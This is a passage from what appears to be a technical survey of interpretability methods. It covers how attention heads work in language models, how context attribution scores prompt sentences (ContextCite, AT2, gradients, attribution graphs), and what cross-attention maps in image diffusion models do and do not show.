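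In their most informative case, the researchers asked the model whether a banana is yellow, which it answered with "Yes", and whether a banana is red, which it answered with "No". The features that carried information from "banana" were similar in the two prompts, but different heads carried it. One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another group did so when they didn't. The researchers then kept the yellow prompt but replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads. The first group attended less to "banana", the second attended more, and the answer changed to "No". The same heads also responded differently to "18+5=23" and "18+6=23". Dangal and Shakya had seen little benefit from raising attention to function words in all heads of their small models, but here changing a few selected heads reversed an answer.

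### Four heads across ordinary text

Kamath and colleagues named heads after their role in the prompt under study and did not expect them to play only that role elsewhere. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examines what heads do across a broad collection of text. Its tool, also called HeadVis, shows the texts on which a head produces its largest attention weights and computes the feature pairs behind any of those weights.

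The first of the four heads is an induction head that matches rhymes. In one poem, it attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" had not occurred before, so the head could not have been matching a repeated word. The strongest feature pair joined an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, on the query side, with a line break after an "ee" sound, on the key side. The output-value part copied the line break, as in any induction head, which made a line break after "gleam" more likely. The head differed from a typical induction head only in that its matching was looser. Other heads matched words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle".

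Earlier work had found that the second head measures the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that it also does two unrelated things. When the tokeniser splits a long word in two, the head attends from the second part to the first, for example from "ability" to "interpret". The tokeniser also splits the years 1000 to 1999 after the first digit, and the head attends from the last three digits to the first, for example from "776" to "1" in 1776. The head's queries, keys and outputs form three separate clusters, one for each behaviour.

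The feature pairs for years seemed to follow a simple rule, "1" followed by three digits. But when the researchers substituted one year after another into the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had shown that 1987 to 1999 were exceptions. Explanations of individual years such as 1776 and 1850 can therefore be correct without describing how the head behaves in general.

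A third head was known for choosing the right option in multiple-choice questions. When Kamath and colleagues asked a model when the Second World War ended, heads found the option "1945" through a feature for "correct answer". But none of the texts on which Luger and colleagues' head was most active contained a multiple-choice question. They included code that classifies sentiment and a dialogue between two speakers. In every example the researchers checked, the head copied something that the model had apparently marked as relevant and was about to repeat or refer to.

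Different features were active in each case, and they pointed in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix mapped them close together. This is some evidence for a single, general behaviour. Luger and colleagues lean towards that view but are not convinced, because "relevant content" is too vague to test. Almost any attended word can seem relevant afterwards, so it is hard to say what example would count against the description.

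The fourth head attends to the item that does not belong. Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that listed five cities and claimed that all were in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. The vectors help explain this, because after subtracting the averages, a country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of other cities. The head lowers the scores of the country's own cities, and the softmax shifts their share of the weight to the remaining tokens, so the head does not seem to search for foreign cities. If the four domestic cities had scores of −2 and the foreign one 0, the foreign city would get 65% of the weight among the five.

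This head was much harder to interpret on ordinary text. Some of its strongest examples were not about places, and in others it attended between places in the same region, with no odd one out. The 98% therefore applies to sentences that the researchers wrote to fit their hypothesis, and they think the mechanism is only part of what the head does.

### When the attended word is not the reason

In a particularly puzzling example, from a text about a trip to Zambia, the fourth head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. The word "a" has nothing to do with countries, but the strongest feature pair behind the score joined an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" with a Zambian feature at "a".

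Luger and colleagues traced the Zambian feature to a head in an earlier layer. That head attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit mentioned earlier in the text, and wrote Zambian features into the vector at "a", where the later head read them. A heat map of the later head would highlight "a", but the word itself would not explain why the head attended to it.

The researchers checked this by replacing "Ivory Coast" with other places. With "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, and with the Zambian capital, Lusaka, it fell to 0.10. This fits a head that suppresses attention between things that belong together. But the median for the other 51 African countries was only 0.27, so most of the fall also occurred when the replacement was a typical African country. The contrast with Zambia therefore can't be the only reason for the original 0.87. Something about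 "Ivory Coast" itself, or how it fits the passage, must also have mattered.

### Finding features by contrast

All of these analyses depend on the features that an auxiliary network happened to learn. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, instead define a feature by comparing cases with and without it. Suppose we want to know whether a head matches items by category. We collect queries that ask for a category, together with keys of items that belong to it and keys of items that don't. For each query and key, we multiply every entry of one by every entry of the other, which gives a square table of products, and we average these tables over each group. Subtracting one average from the other,

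ΔC = C(match) − C(no match)

cancels whatever the two groups have in common. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then extracts the few directions in the queries and keys that account for the difference.

Lee and colleagues first trained single heads on an artificial task where they knew the right answer. The method recovered the number of dimensions of each feature as long as the head had enough dimensions for all the features. When the head had too few, the features shared dimensions and the method no longer separated them properly.

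They then applied it to Llama 3.1-8B, an open model, and studied heads that pick items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, such as fruits and animals, took up a single direction. Swapping this part of the keys between two items moved attention from one to the other, though not all of it. In a second task, the prompt listed nine objects in labelled boxes, and the model had to say which box held one of them. Some heads located the box partly by its place in the order, which took up two or three dimensions, and partly by the object's name, which took up nine or ten. Swapping both parts moved most of the attention. The method also measures how much of each score the chosen features leave unexplained.

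This method only works if the researcher already knows which feature to look for. Comparing countries could confirm that a head distinguishes Zambia from its neighbours, but it would not have led anyone to examine the word "a".

### How far the explanations reach

Learned features have the opposite weakness. They can suggest unexpected explanations but miss part of what the model computes. Kamath and colleagues could not determine how the "correct answer" feature arose at "1945", because the inputs from other positions were in the error term. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier made a graph for a request, written in scrambled letters, for malware, and almost everything on the scrambled words was error. Explanations may therefore be least complete for unusual prompts, which are often the ones that people most want to understand.

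Feature pairs also explain the attention score but not the attention weight, which depends on the competing tokens' scores too. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) deal with this by removing contributions from earlier components one at a time, recomputing the softmax after each removal, until the weight falls below a threshold. They take their directions from the query-key matrix and need no learned features, but the directions are not always easy to interpret. Automatic descriptions passed their test for 63% of the contributions in GPT-2 Small and 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B. The test was lenient, because a description only had to fit the contribution's strongest examples significantly more often than it fit random text.

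The same study gives another reason not to name a head after one task. When GPT-2 had to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something, it used clearly different circuits depending on the order in which the names appeared. Ablation doesn't solve this problem. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that removing a head with several functions disrupts all of them, so the result proves that the head matters but not what it does.

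A single head may not be the right thing to explain. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divided the matrices of a small model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces, training the division so that few pieces matter on any given input. In the attention layer they examined, every query and key piece spanned more than one head. Removing one query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, so several apparent previous-token heads shared part of their mechanism.

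Luger and colleagues had hoped to find a stronger example, a behaviour in a real language model that appears only when several heads are viewed together. Attention to the previous token does not qualify, because it is easy to see in a single head. They knew of no confirmed example. But their detailed evidence covers four heads of one model, some chosen because earlier work had found them interesting, and they examined one pair of tokens at a time. Behaviour spread across many heads would be easy to miss that way.

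## Which parts of a prompt did a text depend on?

Context attribution scores the parts of a prompt by how much an output depended on them. The most direct methods use ablation and don't examine individual attention heads. Removing one part at a time takes many model runs when the prompt is long, and it can miss a fact that the prompt states twice. Much of the later work tries to fix one of these problems.

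### Removing random subsets

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, proposed removing many parts at once. Their method has six steps:

1. Split the supplied text into sources, usually sentences. The user's question stays fixed.
2. Make a number of altered prompts, often 32, by flipping a coin for each source to decide whether to keep it.
3. For each altered prompt, compute the probability p that the model would write the original answer word for word.
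4. Convert p to log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), which have no upper or lower limit and therefore suit a linear model better.
5. Fit the model: log-odds = b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d, where vᵢ is 1 if source i was kept and 0 if not.
6. Use the weight wᵢ as the score of source i.

In step 3, the program feeds the existing answer to the language model instead of having it write a new one, and multiplies together the probabilities the model gives to the answer's tokens. To explain a single sentence of the answer, the program multiplies only the probabilities of that sentence's tokens and leaves the earlier part of the answer in place, so the same 32 runs can be used for every sentence.

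In one example, 32 ablations were enough for a text of 98 sentences. This is possible because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, and the fitting procedure (LASSO) sets most weights to zero by penalising large ones. The number of ablations needed grows in proportion to the number of sources that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on news summaries and two kinds of question answering, using Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini. They measured its accuracy with the linear datamodeling score (LDS) and by how far the answer's probability fell when the top sources were removed. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat averaged attention, gradients, text similarity and removing one source at a time. When the researchers hid a malicious instruction in the text, ContextCite ranked it first more than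 95% of the time. It was less accurate when the sources were single words, possibly because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

These scores differ from the citations that chatbots add to their answers. A citation is supposed to support a statement, whereas ablation is used to find the text that led the model to write it. If a model misreads a sentence and gives a wrong answer, nothing in the prompt supports the answer, but ablation can still identify the misread sentence.

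### When two sentences state the same fact

Suppose sentence A on page 1 of the company's report and sentence B on page 9 both give the head office as Lyon:

| Sentences in the prompt | Probability of "Lyon" |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 |
| B only | 0.89 |
| A only | 0.88 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

Removing sentences A and B together lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.10, a fall of 0.80. Each looks irrelevant when removed alone, because removing only A lowers the probability by 0.01 and removing only B lowers it by 0.02. A sentence's effect is much larger if the other has already been removed. Removing A after B lowers the probability by 0.78, and removing B after A lowers it by 0.79. Averaging each sentence's effect over both orders gives (0.01 + 0.78)/2 = 0.395 for A and (0.02 + 0.79)/2 = 0.405 for B. These averages, called Shapley values, add up to the full 0.80.

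A linear model fitted to the four probabilities gives the same two weights, so random subsets also show that both sentences matter. But the model fits poorly, predicting a probability of 1.09 with both sentences, which is impossible, and 0.29 with neither. Fitting log-odds instead keeps the predicted probabilities below 1, but the two effects still aren't additive.

More copies make the problem worse. If six sentences state the fact, any one of them makes a difference only when the coin flips have removed the other five, which happens on average in one ablation out of 32. There is about a 60% chance that every one of the 32 ablations leaves at least one copy in place, in which case they provide ContextCite with no evidence that the fact matters. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to fail when many sources repeat the same information. They suggest keeping a few ablations out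 of the fit and checking whether the scores predict them, but with six copies this check probably wouldn't reveal the problem either.

### Gradients

Gradient methods need far fewer runs of the model. A single backward pass gives the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to each prompt token, and researchers commonly score a sentence by adding up the sizes of its tokens' gradients.

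However, a gradient is a rate of change at the full prompt, which may be very different from the effect of removal. Imagine that we could fade sentences A and B in gradually, from 0 to 1, and that the probability of "Lyon" followed

p = 0.10 + 0.78a + 0.79b − 0.77ab

which fits all four rows of the table. With both sentences fully present, the slopes are 0.01 for A and 0.02 for B, the same misleading numbers as before. A method called integrated gradients instead averages the slope along a path from an empty input to the real one. If a and b rise together, the slope for A falls from 0.78 to 0.01 and averages 0.395, and the slope for B averages 0.405. In this example, the method gives the same answer as averaging over both orders of removal. In a real model, the points along the path are vectors that correspond to no actual words, so the slopes there may be unreliable.

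Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, use gradients to estimate the effect of removing each part of a prompt on its own, with a guarantee on the error. They compute the slopes exactly by backpropagation and use random combinations of tokens to estimate the curvature that the slopes miss. For an error of about ε, the number of runs grows as √(log(1/ε))/ε, regardless of the prompt's length. The guarantee holds only if interactions among tokens fade quickly enough at higher orders, which the researchers found plausible in experiments on Llama-3.2-1B. Even a perfect estimate of single removals would give sentence A 0.01 and sentence B 0.02.

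### When the model already knew

A sentence can also score low because the model learned the same fact in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tested four attribution methods, including ContextCite, on models before and after extra training on documents that overlapped with the prompt. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the rankings before and after this training was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. Two random orderings of six passages, the number in the study's own benchmark, would average about 0.3. The scores also could not reliably separate passages the model had trained on from new ones.

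Trinh and colleagues call these attributions unfaithful because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its score even if the model already knows the fact. Ablation seems to measure something else. If the model would have written "Lyon" without the report, the answer did not depend on the report, and a low score is correct. But a user may wrongly take the low score to mean that the report doesn't support the answer, and discard the sentence that could have confirmed it.

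### Learning which attention heads to trust

ContextCite has to repeat its ablations for every new answer. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) presented AT2, which learns once per model how to predict the effect of ablations from attention weights. The score of a source s is

score(s) = Σ_h θ_h · a_h(s)

where a_h(s) is the attention that head h gives to all the tokens of s, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and θ_h is a learned coefficient for that head. The sum covers every head in every layer, so Llama-3.1-8B needs 1,024 coefficients.

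Suppose a model has two attention heads. The first has a coefficient of 5 and places 0.20 of its attention on the sentence about Lyon and 0.05 on a sentence about profits. The second has a coefficient of 0.1 and places 0.10 on the Lyon sentence and 0.60 on the profits sentence. If we average the two heads' attention, the profits sentence scores higher, with 0.325 against 0.15. AT2 multiplies each head's attention by its coefficient and adds the results, so the Lyon sentence scores higher, with 1.01 against 0.31.

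To learn the coefficients, the researchers ran 32 random ablations on each of 2,000 examples. They then adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlated as closely as possible with the measured log-odds of the answer. This takes about 64,000 model runs, as many as ContextCite would need for 2,000 answers. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run.

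On summarization and question answering, AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and gradients, and it performed about as well as direct ablation that used many runs per answer. Its lead over averaged attention was especially clear for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaging did poorly. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

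This bears on the dispute of 2019 because it suggests that attention weights contain enough information to predict the effects of many ablations, provided we know which heads to use. But AT2 uses the same coefficients for every text, and Luger and colleagues found that a single head can do unrelated jobs in different texts. AT2 may therefore miss cases in which a usually unhelpful head matters.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 on the chain of thought of DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. They treated each sentence or token of the written thoughts as a source and scored how much the final answer depended on it. AT2 again outperformed averaged attention and gradients and came close to direct ablation. But the ablations hide one part of the thoughts and leave the rest unchanged. An early thought that affected the answer only by leading to a later one may therefore score near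 zero, because the later one is still there.

### Following influence through the answer

Ordinary answers have the same problem. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues give the example of a model that writes, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Removing the birth date from the prompt may barely affect the second sentence, because the first already states it.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace such indirect influence. Their graphs connect pieces of text, unlike Ameisen and colleagues' graphs of features inside a model. For each generated sentence, an existing attribution method scores all earlier sentences, both in the prompt and in the answer. Walker and Ewetz set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1. They then multiply the scores along each path back to the prompt and add up the paths. If A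 is the matrix of direct scores, the total influence is

A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

where each further power adds paths that are one step longer. Suppose the sentence about his age gets 0.9 from the generated sentence about his birth and 0.1 directly from the birth date in the prompt. If the generated sentence about his birth gets 0.8 from the date in the prompt, the date's total influence on the age is 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.82.

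The researchers added these graphs to five attribution methods and tested them on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how fast the output's probability fell. It fell faster with the graph in all 80 comparisons they tabulate for three datasets, although some differences were negligible, such as 0.184 against 0.185. The second test used school mathematics problems with added distractors that read "Unrelated sentence." The graph usually spread the scores more evenly over the sentences needed for the solution, and did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. This test partly measures plausibility, since it assumes that the model relied about equally on every sentence a person would need.

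The underlying methods also ranked differently on the two tests. Without the graph, integrated gradients scored 0.55 on the mathematics test for the 3-billion-parameter Llama, and removing one sentence at a time scored 0.24. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the scores were 0.16 and 0.26. In the deletion test on questions that need several facts, removing sentences did better than integrated gradients for both models in the main comparison, perhaps partly because the test also removes sentences.

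The graph also depends on two simplifications, that influence multiplies along paths and that evidence against a sentence counts as zero. The second seems necessary in practice, since Walker and Ewetz report that allowing negative scores made the results considerably worse.

### Text written by denoising

A diffusion language model starts with a row of masked positions and fills them in over many denoising steps, using text on both sides of a gap rather than writing from left to right. The influence of a prompt token can therefore change from step to step.

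*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) applies integrated gradients separately at each layer and denoising step. The integration path runs from the model's internal vectors with the prompt masked to its vectors with the prompt visible, while the tokens written so far stay fixed. The scores at each step add up to how much the prompt changes the model's support for those tokens.

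Aswal and Hudelot studied DiffuGPT-M, a model with 355 million parameters, using 64 denoising steps. In one task, it had to write the missing third sentence of a five-sentence story. Total attribution to the surrounding sentences averaged 84 at step 11, fell to 59 by step 45 and rose to 64 at step 63. The fall was larger than the late rise, which Aswal and Hudelot emphasise. Attribution also declined over the steps when they scored the story's true third sentence throughout, so the growing number of written tokens doesn't fully explain the fall. The text before the gap received slightly more attribution than the text after it, averaging 34.2 against 32.5.

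In another task, the model had to choose between two options by following a chain of stated facts. Support for the correct option was concentrated on the facts in the chain, most strongly at early denoising steps and in the middle and upper layers. The concentration was 0.150 above chance when the model answered correctly and 0.138 when it answered incorrectly, so its mistakes don't seem to come from overlooking the relevant facts. All these results come from one small model, and the researchers treat gradient scores as hypotheses that still need testing by intervention.

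### What removal does to the text

Every ablation replaces the original prompt with one that nobody wrote, and the remaining text can change meaning. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." If we delete the second sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie, so the ablation changes one fact as well as removing another. In any ablation, the gap itself can also affect the output.

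ContextCite deletes sentences, while AT2 keeps the tokens in place but stops the model from attending to them. ReAGent, one of the methods that Walker and Ewetz tested, replaces words with ones that a second model predicts. In their deletion tests, it did about as well as a method that inserts meaningless end-of-text tokens, with better results in some comparisons and worse in others. This suggests that the choice of replacement mattered little there, but the tests also used end-of-text tokens, which may have favoured the method that inserts them.

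Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over everything that could have stood in a token's place:

score = log [ P(answer | prompt) / Σ_t P(answer | prompt with t) · P(t | rest of prompt) ]

Here t runs over the whole vocabulary, and the last factor gives more weight to tokens that fit the surrounding text, so implausible prompts have little effect on the score. But the sum includes the original token, so the score can't exceed −log P(original token | rest of prompt). If sentence B leads the model to expect "Lyon" in sentence A with a probability of 0.95, that token can score at most 0.05. The method therefore still can't detect dependence on a repeated fact.

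### One output and one wording

A context attribution explains one particular output. If random sampling had produced "Paris" instead, the attribution would have to explain "Paris", and other sentences in the prompt might score highest.

It also applies to only one wording of the prompt. Small changes of format can change a model's answer even when the meaning stays the same, and ContextCite does not test for this because it keeps the question and its wording the same in every ablation. If rewriting the report's bullet points as a table changed the answer from "Lyon" to "Paris", the sentence scores would not show that the layout mattered. The scores may also change with the wording. Shilpika and colleagues cite work from 2021 as evidence that token attributions can be unstable under paraphrase and can depend on how the researcher alters the text.

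Anyone with access to token probabilities can test the explanation of a particular answer by rewriting the prompt in several ways that keep its meaning, computing the probability of the same answer under each version, and repeating the attribution. If "Lyon" stays likely and the same facts still rank highest, the explanation probably doesn't depend on the wording. If the ranking changes, a heat map of the original prompt applies only to that wording.

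## Which words of a prompt shaped which part of an image, and when?

Attention maps show fairly well where the things named in a prompt appear in a generated image, but they are weaker evidence that a word caused what appears there. Establishing that requires changing the word, or the computation that uses it, and comparing the images. Jain and Wallace raised much the same objection to heat maps for text. Images add a complication, because a diffusion model uses the whole prompt at every denoising step, and a word may matter at only some of them.

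### Adding up cross-attention

The cross-attention weights for one token, such as "dog", form a small grid that covers the picture, with a separate grid for every head, layer and denoising step. A model with 16 cross-attention layers and 8 heads per layer would produce 3,840 of these grids for "dog" over 30 steps, so a readable heat map has to combine them.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, introduced a way to do this that later studies still use as a baseline. DAAM, short for diffusion attentive attribution maps, enlarges every grid to the size of the image, because some layers work at a coarser resolution than others. It then adds them up:

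D(x, y) = Σ_steps Σ_layers Σ_heads F(x, y)

where F is one enlarged grid and D(x, y) is the token's total at one point of the image. To get an outline instead of shading, the program keeps only the points whose total is at least a set fraction, such as 0.4, of the highest total on the map.

The researchers had considered more direct methods, but gradients would have needed a separate backward pass for every pixel at every step, and in pilot experiments even minor changes to a prompt produced very different images.

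The test of DAAM used 200 images from Stable Diffusion 2.0. Half of the prompts were captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and half were similar captions with the nouns swapped to make unlikely scenes. Annotators outlined the objects by hand. The score was the intersection over union (IoU), the area that DAAM's map and the outline share divided by the total area they cover. If a dog covers 100 pixels, the map covers 120 and they share 80, the IoU is 80/140, or 57%.

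On the ordinary captions, DAAM averaged 64.8% for 80 common kinds of object and 60.7% for all nouns. Marking the whole image would have scored about 20%, and a model trained on outlines of those 80 kinds scored 84.0% on them. DAAM scored only slightly lower on the unlikely scenes, with 60.8% for the 80 kinds and 58.3% for all nouns.

Verbs and adjectives have no outline to compare a map with, so Tang and colleagues asked people to rate the maps for those words. Most ratings were fair or better, which the researchers present only as evidence that the maps are plausible.

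### Words whose maps overlap

Tang and colleagues then generated 1,000 images from prompts that paired either similar nouns, such as "a giraffe and a zebra", or unrelated ones. Both objects appeared in 52% of the images for similar nouns and 61% for unrelated ones. The maps of similar nouns overlapped more, with an average IoU of 46.7% against 22.9%. Images were correct more than 70% of the time when the overlap was low, and at most 36% of the time when it was high.

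The overlap may partly result from the failure. If the model draws only a giraffe, both words' maps may highlight it. But tokens with similar keys also get similar maps whatever the image contains, because the difference between two tokens' attention scores at an image position is q · (k₁ − k₂)/√d, where q is the position's query and k₁ and k₂ are the tokens' keys. *Text Embedding is Not All You Need* (2024) reports a strong correlation between the similarity of the text vectors and the similarity of the maps. It also reports that the maps do not adequately reflect which words belong together grammatically.

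Adjectives' maps spread more widely than those of the nouns they describe. On average, 78% of a noun's area lay inside its adjective's map, but only 62% of the adjective's area lay inside the noun's. Maps can also spill into parts of the picture that the prompt doesn't mention, because the attention at every position has to be divided among the prompt's tokens. *Expressive Text-to-Image Generation with Rich Text* (2023) shows an averaged map for "shirt" that covered some of the background, so using it to recolour the shirt coloured the background too.

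### Maps from joint attention

Joint attention can provide similar maps in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. *Seg4Diff* (2025) takes the attention weights from image positions to text tokens in one layer and averages them across that layer's heads. The ninth layer of Stable Diffusion 3 gave the best outlines.

Joint attention makes it harder to map a word that isn't in the prompt. Adding the word would change the image, because every position can gather information from it. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a one-way connection. The user chooses some words, called concepts, and the program gives each one a vector. At every layer, the concept vectors gather information from the image and from each other, using the matrices the model normally applies to the prompt. The image and prompt vectors gather no information from the concept vectors, so the picture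 doesn't change.

ConceptAttention also replaces attention weights with a comparison of attention outputs, the vectors that result from mixing the values. For an image position with output o_x and a set of concepts with outputs o_c, the map is

softmax(o_x · o_c)

taken across the concepts and averaged over layers. Two outputs are similar when the image position and the concept have gathered similar information, even if neither gave the other much weight. On ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 photographs with outlined objects, this raised the average IoU for FLUX from 59.9% with raw attention to 71.0%.

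Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *AnchorDiff*, found that such maps often leak onto similar objects, for example from a lion to a tiger. Their method takes only the single highest point of a concept's attention map. It then spreads outwards from there to image positions that the model treats alike, judging by the attention between image positions. They also built a test from 1,272 images, each with two or three lookalike objects, and measured how much of a map's total response to those objects fell on the wrong ones:

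| Method and model | IoU on ImageNet-Segmentation, Helbling and colleagues | Same, Zhang and Zhang | Response on the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM, Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.6% | 72.1% | 44.1% |
| DAAM, Stable Diffusion XL | 64.6% | 70.0% | 50.7% |
| Raw attention, FLUX | 59.9% | – | – |
| ConceptAttention, FLUX | 71.0% | – | – |
| Raw attention, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | – | 62.0% | 28.5% |
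| Seg4Diff, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | – | 66.0% | 19.1% |
| ConceptAttention, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | – | 72.0% | 26.4% |
| AnchorDiff, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | – | 77.3% | 12.2% |

The two studies' scores for DAAM on Stable Diffusion 2 differ by more than 24 points, so a lead of a few points on this benchmark means little. The last column is more informative. If two lookalikes are the same size, a map that doesn't distinguish between them would put 50% of its response on the wrong one, and DAAM put about that much there on Stable Diffusion XL.

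A concept's map also depends on the other concepts in the list. When Zhang and Zhang gave ConceptAttention only the object's name, without background words such as "grass" and "sky", its IoU on Stable Diffusion 3.5 fell from 72.0% to 55.2%. The image and the model's processing of it were the same in both cases.

### Does finding the object show the cause?

A ConceptAttention map can locate an object without showing what caused it to appear. The concept vectors cannot affect the image, so a good map for "sky" would look just as good if the prompt had never mentioned the sky. The benchmarks in the table use existing images, mostly photographs, which no prompt produced. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) runs the ConceptAttention benchmark with an empty prompt. High scores therefore show that the model can recognise a dog and match it with the word "dog", but not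 that the word put a dog in a picture.

The improvements in AnchorDiff also depend little on the influence of words. The word determines only where the map starts, and relations within the image determine its shape.

Text encoders fill the unused places of a short prompt with padding tokens, which have no meaning. *Seg4Diff* reports that in images generated from padding alone, the attention maps of individual padding tokens covered coherent objects or parts of objects. A token's object-shaped map therefore doesn't imply that its meaning shaped the object.

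A word's map can also highlight an area when the object is missing from the image. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) describes an image in which the model drew the cat from the prompt but not the frog. The map for "frog" highlighted irrelevant regions. DAAM's outlines would have the same problem, since a threshold set relative to a map's own maximum always marks something. *Attend-and-Excite* then adjusted the noisy image during generation until each subject had an attention weight of at least 0.8 somewhere. The frog appeared, and its map matched it. This suggests that attention to "frog" helps produce a frog, but the adjustment changed the image as well as the weights, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

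*Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) intervenes on the attention maps. The method saves the attention weights while the model generates an image from one prompt, then reuses them when it generates another from an edited prompt. The second image keeps the layout of the first even though its content changes. This is good evidence that the maps help determine where things go, which is more than the experiments on raising attention in small language models could show.

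Tang and colleagues used the same technique to show what the maps leave out. They held the attention maps fixed and changed one word in "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed". Replacing "rusty" with "wooden" turned both the shovel and the shed wooden, and replacing it with "metallic" turned the shed grey. Because the maps were identical, they cannot explain the difference between the sheds, which must have come through the value vectors. The original map for "rusty" did cover much of the shed, which was a useful warning that the word could affect more than the shovel.

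The layers that locate objects best can also differ from the layers an image depends on most. Helbling and colleagues found that later layers of FLUX located objects better than earlier ones. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) set the keys and values to zero in three neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much worse the images fitted 100 prompts. In FLUX, the fit worsened most when layers 1 to 3 were changed. The two studies may have used different versions of FLUX, but their results are compatible. Damage in an early layer affects every layer after it, while a late layer may show clearly where an object is because earlier layers have already passed on that information.

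In Stable Diffusion 3, the two kinds of evidence agree better. The ninth layer, which gave the best outlines, also had unusually long value vectors for text tokens. When *Seg4Diff* blurred the image-to-text attention in layers like this one, the images stopped matching their prompts, while blurring other layers changed little. The paper shows this with example images but doesn't measure how often it happens.

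### Words mix before the image model receives them

The heat map for "pool" shows which image positions attended to the token "pool". But the text encoder mixes information between tokens before this attention happens, so the vector at "pool" may include information from other words or lack some of the word's own meaning.

Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, tested what a few chosen tokens hold by encoding the full prompt, replacing the vectors of all other tokens with those of padding tokens, and generating an image from the result. In the version of FLUX that they studied in most detail, "pool" from the prompt "a pool by a table" produced a pool table, while "pool" from "a pool by a chair" produced a swimming pool. An accurate map for "pool" in the first prompt would therefore mark a pool table, even though only the word "table" explains why it is there.

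Such mixing was uncommon. Among 15,950 pairs of items (words or expressions with a single meaning), one item's vectors made the other appear in the image in about 11% of cases. In "a green dog", the token "dog" held no visible trace of green. The exact percentage is uncertain because a vision-language model judged the images, and it agreed with human annotators only 81% of the time on this task.

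The direction of mixing depends on the encoder. FLUX uses the T5 encoder, in which a later word can change an earlier one. In CLIP, the encoder in many older models, information flows only from left to right, so a later "table" could not change "pool". In the wooden shed example, "shed" came after "wooden" in the prompt, so its vector might already have held some of the adjective's meaning. We can't tell from the heat maps whether the wood in the shed came from the broad attention to "wooden" or from a changed vector at "shed".

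The meaning of a longer expression can also be concentrated in one token. In "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", the token "Gate" alone was enough to produce an image of the bridge. Across the prompts, 52% of the tokens in multi-token items could not produce their item on their own. Kaplan and colleagues removed all such tokens from 339 prompts after encoding. Of the prompts that had produced matching images, 98% still did, and overall about 12 more prompts succeeded than before.

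A heat map may well mark the bridge for "Golden" too, although removing that token's vector would probably change nothing. The user may still have needed the word to help the encoder put the right meaning into "Gate". Testing a word's whole influence requires deleting it from the prompt, because deleting its vector after encoding tests only what the image model takes from that token directly.

Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, removed the mixing between words. They replaced each token's vector with the average of its vectors from unrelated sentences where it appeared in the same position. The average keeps the word's meaning and position but holds no information about the rest of the prompt. Given these averages, Stable Diffusion 3 and two FLUX models produced images that an automatic judge rated about as highly as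 the normal ones. The models could still distinguish "a white box on a black box" from the reverse, so the image model, rather than the text encoder, must have matched each colour to its box.

This is consistent with the pool table example, because an image model may work without the encoder's mixing and still be affected by it when it is present. But the problem for heat maps then occurs further along, inside the image model, where joint attention may have mixed "box" into the token "white" before the late layer whose map shows where that token received attention.

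### Changing words without access to the model

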